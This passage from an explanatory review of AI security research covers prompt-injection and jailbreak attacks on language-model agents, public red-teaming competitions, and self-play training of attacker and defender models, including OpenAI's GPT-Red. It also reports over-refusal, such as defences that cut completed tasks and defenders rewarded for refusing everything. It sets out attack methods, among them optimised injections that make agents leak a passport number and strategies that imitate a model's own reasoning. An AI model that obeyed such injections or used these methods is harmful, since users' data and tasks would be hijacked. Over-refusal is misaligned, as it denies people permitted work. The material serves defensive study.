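The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any test of a defence on that model using this attack would have measured 0% attack success whether or not the defence did anything. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks Gemini completed.

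As the table shows, Spotlighting and PIGuard were only partly broken on GPT-5 Mini, where they kept the search's success rate below 50%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would defeat these defences too, but they didn't test it. They also left out defences that make an agent choose its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. Most of AgentDojo's attacks can't work against such an agent, although it can do fewer kinds of task.

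### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues mostly chose the attacker they expected to work best on each defence, so their results allow few comparisons between attackers. They never tested reinforcement learning and search against the same defence. GCG, a gradient method, did almost as well as reinforcement learning against the RPO defence, but Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient methods unreliable for text and recommend the other attackers.

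Human competitors and the search attacker both attempted the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, the search had a single run at each scenario, while the human result combines the attempts of many people, sometimes several hundred. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search therefore performed roughly as well as a strong individual competitor, and several independent runs might have brought it closer to the combined human result. Longer runs would probably have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

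The human success rates per attempt are hard to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, people succeeded in 9.3% of their submissions with no defence and in 23.8% with the PromptGuard detector. The detector probably didn't make the model easier to attack. People may have put more effort into one challenge, or reused an attack they already knew would work.

The search attacker tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new technique, though they looked only briefly. Against StruQ, the reinforcement learning attacker could choose the phrase that the target had to produce, and it learned to repeat that phrase many times because models tend to echo repeated text. This earned a high score without revealing anything about the defence, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

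### What adversarial training did for Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that it had been running adaptive attacks on its own models. In a typical test, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise an email. The email contains an injection, which succeeds only if Gemini calls a tool that sends the number to the attacker. Because the attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, the team optimised each injection on many invented conversations and tested it on 500 others.

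The team used three methods to find injections. In the first, one model wrote injections and another suggested improvements, based on the probability that Gemini would make the harmful call. The second added random tokens to a plain request and kept those that raised this probability. In early trials it was more efficient than GCG at finding injections that also worked on other prompts. The third, TAP, needed a new score, because a judge can rate how harmful a chatbot's reply is, but a tool call either sends the passport number or doesn't. The team instead counted how many characters differed between Gemini's output and the harmful call. An injection that made Gemini call the right tool but leave out the number then scored better than one that had no effect.

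In every setting, at least one of the methods found an injection that worked against Gemini 2.0 with no defences in more than 70% of the unseen conversations. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in nearly every setting. These figures are for the best injection each method found, so they show what a patient attacker could achieve rather than how often an average attempt works.

The team then had a model rewrite successful injections for new situations and added the resulting thousands of varied examples to the training data for Gemini 2.5. They report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably weakening it at other tasks, a useful result because many researchers had expected adversarial training to damage a model's general abilities. But they say that such training mainly improves resistance to known attacks, that nobody can list all possible attacks, and that a model needs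 other safeguards around it. They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

Later tests support their caution. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every undefended scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the generation Google trained this way. The median successful search took only 13 queries. The trained model was still easy to break, but this doesn't show that the training was useless, because they didn't run the same search on an untrained version.

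### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, ran two more competitions with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
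| Date | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

In the first competition, people could use direct or indirect attacks to try to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records or buying something for a user who was too young. Every model failed at least once in every kind of scenario. Claude models were the most robust. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where indirect injections succeeded in 36.8% of sessions and direct attacks in 4.2%. The overall success rate of 12.7% is much higher than the rate of about 3.4% implied by 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, probably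 because one session could include several attempts.

The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attacks per scenario raised this to nearly 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, and extra reasoning time made little difference.

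The second competition covered only indirect injections and also required that the user not notice the attack. For example, an agent checking for urgent emails might mark an email about an important deadline as read, then leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final reply showed any sign of the attack.

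Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions on its reply. Agents using ordinary tools were the easiest to attack (4.82%), followed by agents operating a computer screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The coding scenarios used real transcripts, which may have more closely resembled the models' safety training.

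These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt, because people could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, people would have broken Opus in about 80% of the scenarios. They broke it in only 13, or 35%, so some scenarios were evidently much harder than others or received much less attention.

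Attackers in this competition had advantages that real ones usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which tool call they had to cause. The organisers also turned off the developers' separate filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode. But each attack had only one chance to influence the agent, and an attacker who can plant several messages might do better.

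The techniques were mostly familiar. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Planting text that imitates the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Most of the other strategies had rates between 3% and 4%, so success depended less on the strategy than on the model. Some attacks worked on several models with hardly any change. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect what a small group of skilled attackers knew.

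Gray Swan repeated the second competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI has run GPT-Red on the competition's scenarios.

### How developers test in 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. Because regression tests use a fixed list of attacks, they can show only that old weaknesses haven't returned, so the new rounds are better evidence. OpenAI concludes that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI also used automated attackers to look for universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards around GPT-5.6, and used the results to improve those safeguards.

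Anthropic's safety document for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, has separate sections on external testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for working attacks. Anthropic's documents also give success rates for different numbers of attempts, which can differ greatly. In the competition, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, counting every failed draft that people tried. In another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

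Attack success depends just as much on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic reported far lower figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be about 2%. The result also depends on the attacker's strength, since MELON and PIGuard had also shown a 0% attack success rate against a fixed attack.

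Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
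| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and describes it as much more robust to injections. Anthropic is a competitor and chose which results to publish, but the benchmark comes from an outside company. The benchmark result and OpenAI's description can both be true if the training helped mainly against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red generates.

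## Attacker and defender trained together: self-play research, 2023 to 2026

RL-Hammer and PISmith learn to attack a model whose weights never change, so they can earn a high reward by exploiting a single weakness. Defences such as Meta-SecAlign learn to resist attacks prepared in advance. In both cases, one side learns the particular weaknesses of an opponent that doesn't change. Self-play trains both sides at once. When the attacker finds an attack that works, the defender learns to resist it, and the attacker has to look for another.

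An attacker trained against a fixed target can become repetitive. In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 54.7% of one such attacker's questions were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing someone, mostly in the same few phrasings.

### Taking turns

The earliest of these methods alternated between the two sides. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with two copies of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which they had trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. One copy was the attacker. It practised on about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people, learning to read one prompt and write another on the same subject in the same style. Each round then went as follows:

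1. The attacker read prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered them, and two reward models (models trained to predict human ratings) scored each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.
4. The target trained on those of its own answers that scored well on both counts.

The helpfulness score kept flat refusals out of the target's training data. In one example, the target's refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so MART discarded the answer. It kept an answer about avoiding tax that warned against evasion and then listed legal ways to save money.

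The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model.

| Prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, not used in training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Newly written by the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. By the fourth, so few of its prompts worked that Ge and colleagues could no longer collect enough training data, and they stopped. The sparse-reward problem in RL-Hammer and PISmith is similar. Training the attacker helped, though. An attacker that was prompted with examples but never trained succeeded least often and improved the target's safety the least. GCG suffixes drew the most unsafe answers in the first round, but lost much of their effect once the target had trained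 on them.

The reward model measured an 84.7% drop in unsafe answers to the human-written prompts. Human raters found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. The human ratings are the better measure because the reward model had also selected the training data.

Ma and colleagues modeled the contest as a game and looked for its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Their attacker and defender talk over several turns, so an attacker can recover from an early refusal. They also train a population of attackers instead of one, because a defender that trains only against role-play, for example, may stay weak against claims of authority or lose resistance it had already learned. Their program repeatedly works out which mix of strategies is hardest to exploit and improves both sides against it. It also uses a measure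 of diversity to keep the attackers from becoming alike.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Keeping a population of large models takes a lot of computing resources. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a single model that plays both attacker and defender and updates its weights after every batch of games. They call the method Self-RedTeam, and a first version appeared in 2025.

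Each game begins with a seed, a plain request that is either harmful or benign. A benign seed might be a request for a program that reads public government files, which resembles a harmful request to delete government files. The model, as attacker, rewrites the seed to disguise a harmful request as innocent, or to make a benign one look suspicious so that the defender will wrongly refuse it. The same model then answers as defender. In both roles it first writes out reasoning that the opponent never sees.

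A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. If each is worth one point, the defender earns the following:

| Prompt | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Says something harmless without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
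| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker earns the opposite of each total, which makes the game zero-sum. If r is the defender's reward, training looks for

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average of r(prompt, reply).

Both roles also get a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for keeping a harmful seed harmful and a benign seed benign.

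### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. They use a simplified reward in which an unsafe reply earns −1, a safe one earns zero or more, and a refusal earns zero.

To prove this, suppose that at an equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. Because the attacker is already doing as well as it can at equilibrium, the defender must be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so the pair is not at an equilibrium.

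The guarantee depends on several conditions. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so the theorem does not cover anything the judge misses. The attacker must be able to send any prompt. The game must also reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem does not prove it will.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas a language model samples its replies. For such a model, the proof shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. If good replies to a prompt earn more than zero, a defender could meet that condition and still give a harmful reply once in a hundred tries.

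### How robust the trained models are

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates for two of them, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The first three rows are for fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. In the other three, a program attacked the model directly.

| Attack | 7B, before | 7B, after | 14B, before | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
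| WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 48.9% | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 39.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 27.8% | 16.1% | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% | 33.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% | 80% | 76% | 66% |

Self-play cut most of these rates by 40% to 50%, which still leaves the model far from the theoretical equilibrium, where its replies are safe. It helped least against X-Teaming, in which GPT-4o plans an attack over several turns, whereas Self-RedTeam's games last only one turn. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, matches the result for plain harmful requests with no attack, where a Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

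Some of the gain would have come from any extra safety training. To find out how much, the team trained the 14B model only as a defender, on fixed prompts. WildJailbreak prompts then succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play, but the two models were almost equal on DAN prompts (10.4% and 10.6%). The seeds also came from the WildJailbreak dataset, so that benchmark may favour self-play somewhat. The team also reports that self-play produced more varied attacks, by 17.8% on one measure. Generating them increased training time by a little under half.

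Playing the game made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On a benchmark that compares its answers with GPT-4o's, the 14B model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training raised it to 38.1%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks also rose, from 27.2% to the 37.2% in the table. The private reasoning mattered most for the Llama models. Without it, the 8B model complied with only 53% of benign requests that looked like attacks, while the full method reached 94%.

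### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that a defender can satisfy the theorem and still be useless. A small version of the game shows why. The attacker sends either a harmful request or a benign one. The defender either refuses everything or refuses only harmful requests. A refusal earns 0, as in the theorem, and in this example a helpful answer to a benign request earns +1. The table gives the defender's payoff, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of it.

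| | Attacker sends a harmful request | Attacker sends a benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Defender refuses only harmful requests | 0 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker sends a harmful request and the defender refuses everything. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy. A more selective defender would still refuse the harmful request, and if the attacker sent a benign request instead, the defender would refuse that too. There is also an equilibrium in which the attacker sends a harmful request and the defender refuses only harmful ones, since the attacker would lose a point by sending a benign one. Both equilibria have a payoff of 0, so training on the payoff doesn't favor the selective defender, even though it is more useful.

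Refusing everything ties with refusing selectively only if the attacker never sends a benign request. If half the requests must be benign, refusing everything still earns 0 on average, but the selective defender earns 0.5. Self-RedTeam roughly meets this condition, because half its seeds are benign and the attacker is rewarded for keeping them benign. Its trained Qwen models still complied with at least 96% of benign requests that looked suspicious. A Llama model whose safety training had been removed before the experiment fell from 99% to 81%, so it did refuse more benign requests, but far from all of them. The objection therefore shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model, but it is much weaker against the training that Liu and colleagues actually ran.

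In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restate the game with limits on both players. The attacker must remain able to write benign prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but its proof relies on letting the defender switch to refusing everything, which the new limits forbid. The proof can be repaired if the defender can instead switch to refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones safely. This assumes that a real model can tell harmful prompts from benign ones however well the attacker disguises them, which is the skill self-play is supposed to teach.

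### Does a model go easy on itself?

The second objection concerns the shared weights. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update, for a prompt and reply that earn the defender r, as

r × (∇ log p(reply | prompt) − ∇ log p(prompt)),

where ∇ is the change in the weights that would most increase the term after it. When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

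Two separate models would receive the same pushes, but each would receive only its own. Here both pushes act on one set of weights. Suppose the model, as attacker, gets a harmful request answered by posing as a teacher. As attacker it should now pose as a teacher more often, and as defender it should become suspicious of teachers. Becoming suspicious may also make it less inclined to write such prompts. For a small defender update with step size η, the attacker's expected reward changes by approximately

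η × (attacker's gradient · defender's gradient).

The dot product is negative when the two gradients point in opposing directions, and then every improvement in defence weakens the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues expect the model to drift towards prompts it already handles well, which they call self-consistency. The defender would then look safe because the attacks had become weaker.

The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but not that they do, because the product can be positive or negative. Self-RedTeam's design gives some evidence of a problem, since Liu and colleagues found it critical to rescale each role's rewards separately before a single model could learn from both.

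### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose separating the roles with a method they call Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS). They freeze the original model and give each role its own LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen ones, so training the attacker's adapter doesn't change the defender's. Each adapter is at most about 3% of the model's size.

For the comparison, each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as judge. In cross-play, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. In a second test, both attackers faced the original Qwen model.

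| Test | ABS attacker | Self-RedTeam attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play, 3B | 17% | 6% |
| Cross-play, 7B | 18% | 6% |
| Against the original model, 3B | 35% | 18% |
| Against the original model, 7B | 24% | 9% |

The paper summarises these gains as around 10% in cross-play and 15% against the original model, meaning percentage points of attack success. In relative terms, the ABS attackers succeeded two to three times as often. The cross-play result alone can't show whether ABS has the better attacker or defender, because both differ between the two columns. The test against the original model isolates the attacker, and gaps of 15 and 17 points are probably too large to be chance with 100 requests.

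Whether self-consistency caused the gap is less clear. The 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote instructions for improving the prompt instead of an attack, according to a GPT-5.4 analysis that the paper reproduces. The ABS attackers also wrote longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens at 3B compared with 59 for Self-RedTeam.

The ABS models defended clearly better than the Self-RedTeam models at 3B and about as well at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam resisted most of the attack sets better, including HarmBench (5.6% against 9.3%) and WildJailbreak (66% against 71%). If sharing weights badly weakened the attacker, one would expect the defender to suffer at that size too. Perhaps larger models have enough capacity to keep the two roles separate, or small adapters limit how much a large model can learn. ABS training also sometimes broke down, and the model produced only exclamation marks.

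### A game that is not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, went further and trained the attacker and defender as separate models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum reward, because it makes the attacker's job too easy. Under that reward, the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither helps with a benign request nor handles a harmful one well, even though neither model learns anything about safety.

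AdvGame instead gives the attacker the defender's two goals, swapped between harmful and benign seeds. On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker tries to make it comply. On a benign seed, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect. A gibberish response is neither compliance nor a good deflection, so it no longer counts as a success for the attacker.

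The judge compares two replies and picks the better one, as in Rainbow Teaming, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at giving scores. Each model then learns from the winner w and loser l by minimising

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p is the probability that the model now gives a text, p₀ is the probability that it gave at the start, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At first the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the model doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.626. The defender compares two replies to the same prompt, and the attacker compares two prompts by the replies they drew.

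Paulus and colleagues ran three earlier attack programs on the defenders, using the HarmBench requests. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
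| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame has a large lead against readable attacks but almost none against GCG's noisy suffixes. Its attacker writes only readable text, so the defender never trained on anything like GCG. AdvGame also made Llama refuse more benign requests that look suspicious, with compliance falling from 98.8% to 69.9%. Self-RedTeam's result on Llama was similar in this comparison, at 72.8%.

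The team's tests suggest that other choices contributed more to the lead than the separate models and the new reward did. The team changed one part of AdvGame at a time on the Qwen model and measured how often fixed sets of attacks succeeded.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker that never improves | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
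| Judge that scores one reply at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row needs explaining. AdvGame normally generates its games with a running average of each model's recent weights, which keeps each model from overreacting to the other's latest change. Without this average, or with a judge that gave scores, the defender became far weaker. When the attacker learned only the required format and did not improve at attacking, the defender's HarmBench results stayed close to those of the full method, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded about twice as often. Training the attacker therefore helped, but the way the two models learned from each game mattered more.

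Another version of AdvGame kept the separate models and the swapped goals but trained with GRPO, which learns from scores much as Self-RedTeam's method does. Its rates on the same three tests were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%, compared with 16.8%, 41.1% and 36.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also had far more computing time, since its runs could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four processors of the same type.

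### Replaying old failures

A defender that always trains against the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender (5 − score)/4, so their rewards add up to 1.

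The program stores the goals on which the attacker failed and the prompts on which the defender failed, and replays them later. It chooses what to replay with a formula like the one GPTFuzzer uses to pick templates, but replaces the average success with 1 minus the item's latest reward. This favours items with the lowest latest reward and those replayed least. Once an item's reward passes a threshold, the program removes it.

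On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4% and GCG's from 85.2% to 1.7%. With MART, the rates were 12.1% for PAIR and 26.8% for GCG. The advantage over the best competing method was smaller or absent on Vicuna, where GCG succeeded 8.5% of the time against ACE-Safety and 8.8% against Safety Self-Play.

The always-refuse objection applies most directly to this design. Wang and colleagues train on 5,000 harmful goals and no benign ones, and the defender earns the full reward for refusing, so a model that refused every request would always earn the full reward.

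### Small models and single prompts

The self-play models in these experiments have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. MART used larger models, with 65 billion parameters, but they date from 2023. An 8B Llama model with its safety training intact refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with the refusals removed.

The studies also report different baseline success rates for attacks on the same model. Liu and colleagues measured PAIR's success rate on the original Qwen2.5-7B at 31%, Paulus and colleagues at 45% and Wang and colleagues at 80%. The three groups used different requests, judges or settings, so Safety Self-Play's 2.4% against PAIR is not evidence that it beats AdvGame's 7.2%. Other groups have retested only one of the newer methods, Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, Paulus and colleagues found that it cut the success rate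 on the 7B model from 70% to 41%, a relative drop close to the one originally claimed, while La Malfa and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 90% to 73%.

Nearly all of this work concerns jailbreaks of chatbots. One exception is *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), which trains agents against a population of attackers that write prompt injections. Self-play games designed for chatbots don't carry over directly to this setting, because they reward the defender for refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones, whereas an agent should ignore even a harmless injection and finish the user's task. OpenAI's GPT-Red applies self-play to prompt injections, using computing power on the scale of a frontier training run.

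## GPT-Red: self-play at the scale of a frontier training run, July 2026

Most self-play research has trained small models on single chatbot prompts. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a frontier model that learned mainly to plant prompt injections in material that agents read. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 production model takes. OpenAI calls this the largest published run of its kind for safety. It also used attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red to train its production models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to its paper, or GPT-5.3 according to its post.

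### What the attacker can change and see

OpenAI lets GPT-Red change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. An attacker that could rewrite everything an agent reads would win easily, and the developer would learn little from it. If the agent searches the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the agent is making slides, GPT-Red can add or alter a downloaded market report. It can't change privileged files such as AGENTS.md, where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

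GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the response or file it will change. It has black-box access to the defender, with a limited number of queries. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. Somebody who plants an injection on a real web page would see none of this. The threat model therefore sets realistic limits on what an attacker can write but lets it learn more than a real attacker could, which suits a developer that wants to find weaknesses first.

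Each scenario also has a goal, such as sending simulated private data to an outside server, running untrusted code or deleting a directory. Sometimes the attack must match the format of the tool response or stay within a set length. Ordinary programs and language models check these conditions and reject attacks that break them. OpenAI judged the checks highly effective after inspecting results, but gave no error rate.

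### A harness for testing drafts

GPT-Red works with a terminal and a tool that queries the defender. It writes a draft attack to a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the draft at the chosen point, runs the defender, and returns a record of the run, often with token probabilities and comments from judge models. Because the draft is in a file, GPT-Red can change one sentence and test again without rewriting the whole attack. It submits an attack when it judges the draft ready or runs out of time.

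GPT-Red can also use the terminal to write its own search programs. In one logged example, the defender had to report the leftmost European car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a message containing two brands, with labels suggesting that the part with the first brand didn't belong to the message. It then wrote a script that sent the defender five versions of these labels, five times each. Four versions made the defender report the second brand every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four reliable versions, and it worked again. In another case, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups and working out which group contained it. TAP follows a branching search programmed in advance, whereas GPT-Red can write whatever search a task seems to need.

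OpenAI tested how much the harness helps before any attack training. The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and its weights stayed fixed. It tried to get a defender to break a rule in its system or developer message, either in independent attempts or in the same number of sequential attempts where it saw each result. The sequential attacker succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage was greatest with many queries.

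PAIR's attacker, by contrast, gained little from long conversations because it got stuck repeating itself. The difference could be because OpenAI's attacker was a much newer model, or because it received far more information than a refusal provides.

### The training loop

OpenAI starts both sides from strong reasoning models and repeats seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
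2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and what the attack should achieve. It gives the attacker this goal and the information that the threat model allows.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. It inserts a valid attack at the chosen point, and the defender continues the task from there.
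6. It works out the rewards, checking whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the defender.

The zero in step 4 removes any incentive to cheat. Without it, GPT-Red could learn, for example, to rewrite the search tool's output format, which someone who controls only one web page can't do.

The rewards for attacker and defender are usually separate. Suppose a success is worth one point, and an agent choosing a restaurant reads an injection telling it to add an entry called "hello" to the user's calendar. If the agent adds the entry, the attacker earns a point. If it ignores the injection and recommends a restaurant, the defender earns a point. If it notices the injection and abandons the task, neither earns anything.

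That last outcome avoids two problems in earlier self-play. La Malfa and colleagues pointed out that a defender can do well in a zero-sum game by refusing everything, but here a defender that gives up gets no reward. Paulus and colleagues found that a zero-sum attacker can win by confusing its opponent into writing gibberish, but GPT-Red is rewarded for gibberish only if the injected goal was to produce it.

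In a smaller run on rule-breaking tasks, the attacker's success rate against one defender rose and fell repeatedly as the defender learned to resist each strategy and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system message early on and developed more elaborate attacks later. MART had stopped after four rounds because its attacker could no longer keep up with the target, but OpenAI did not see this happen.

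OpenAI also saved copies of both models during training and tested them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat old opponents while adapting to new ones. OpenAI reports, without giving the data, that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained against. Using several defenders instead of one also made the attacks more varied.

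For the full run, OpenAI mixed in some of its standard training so that GPT-Red would stay honest and remain good at following instructions and working in a coding environment. An attacker needs those two skills to use the harness.

### Ordinary tasks as attack environments

RL-Hammer trained on 30 attacker instructions, and PISmith started from 100 question-answering examples. OpenAI needed far more scenarios and got most of them by converting tasks it already used to train agents. Each converted task pauses the agent at one tool call and lets the attacker edit a marked part of the tool's response. Suppose the task is to find a free afternoon in the user's calendar. When the agent requests the calendar, the attacker rewrites the description of one event before the agent reads it. The original task's check can still determine whether the agent found a free afternoon.

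The supply of attack scenarios therefore grows as the company adds ordinary training tasks. OpenAI describes these kinds:

| Task | What the attacker can edit |
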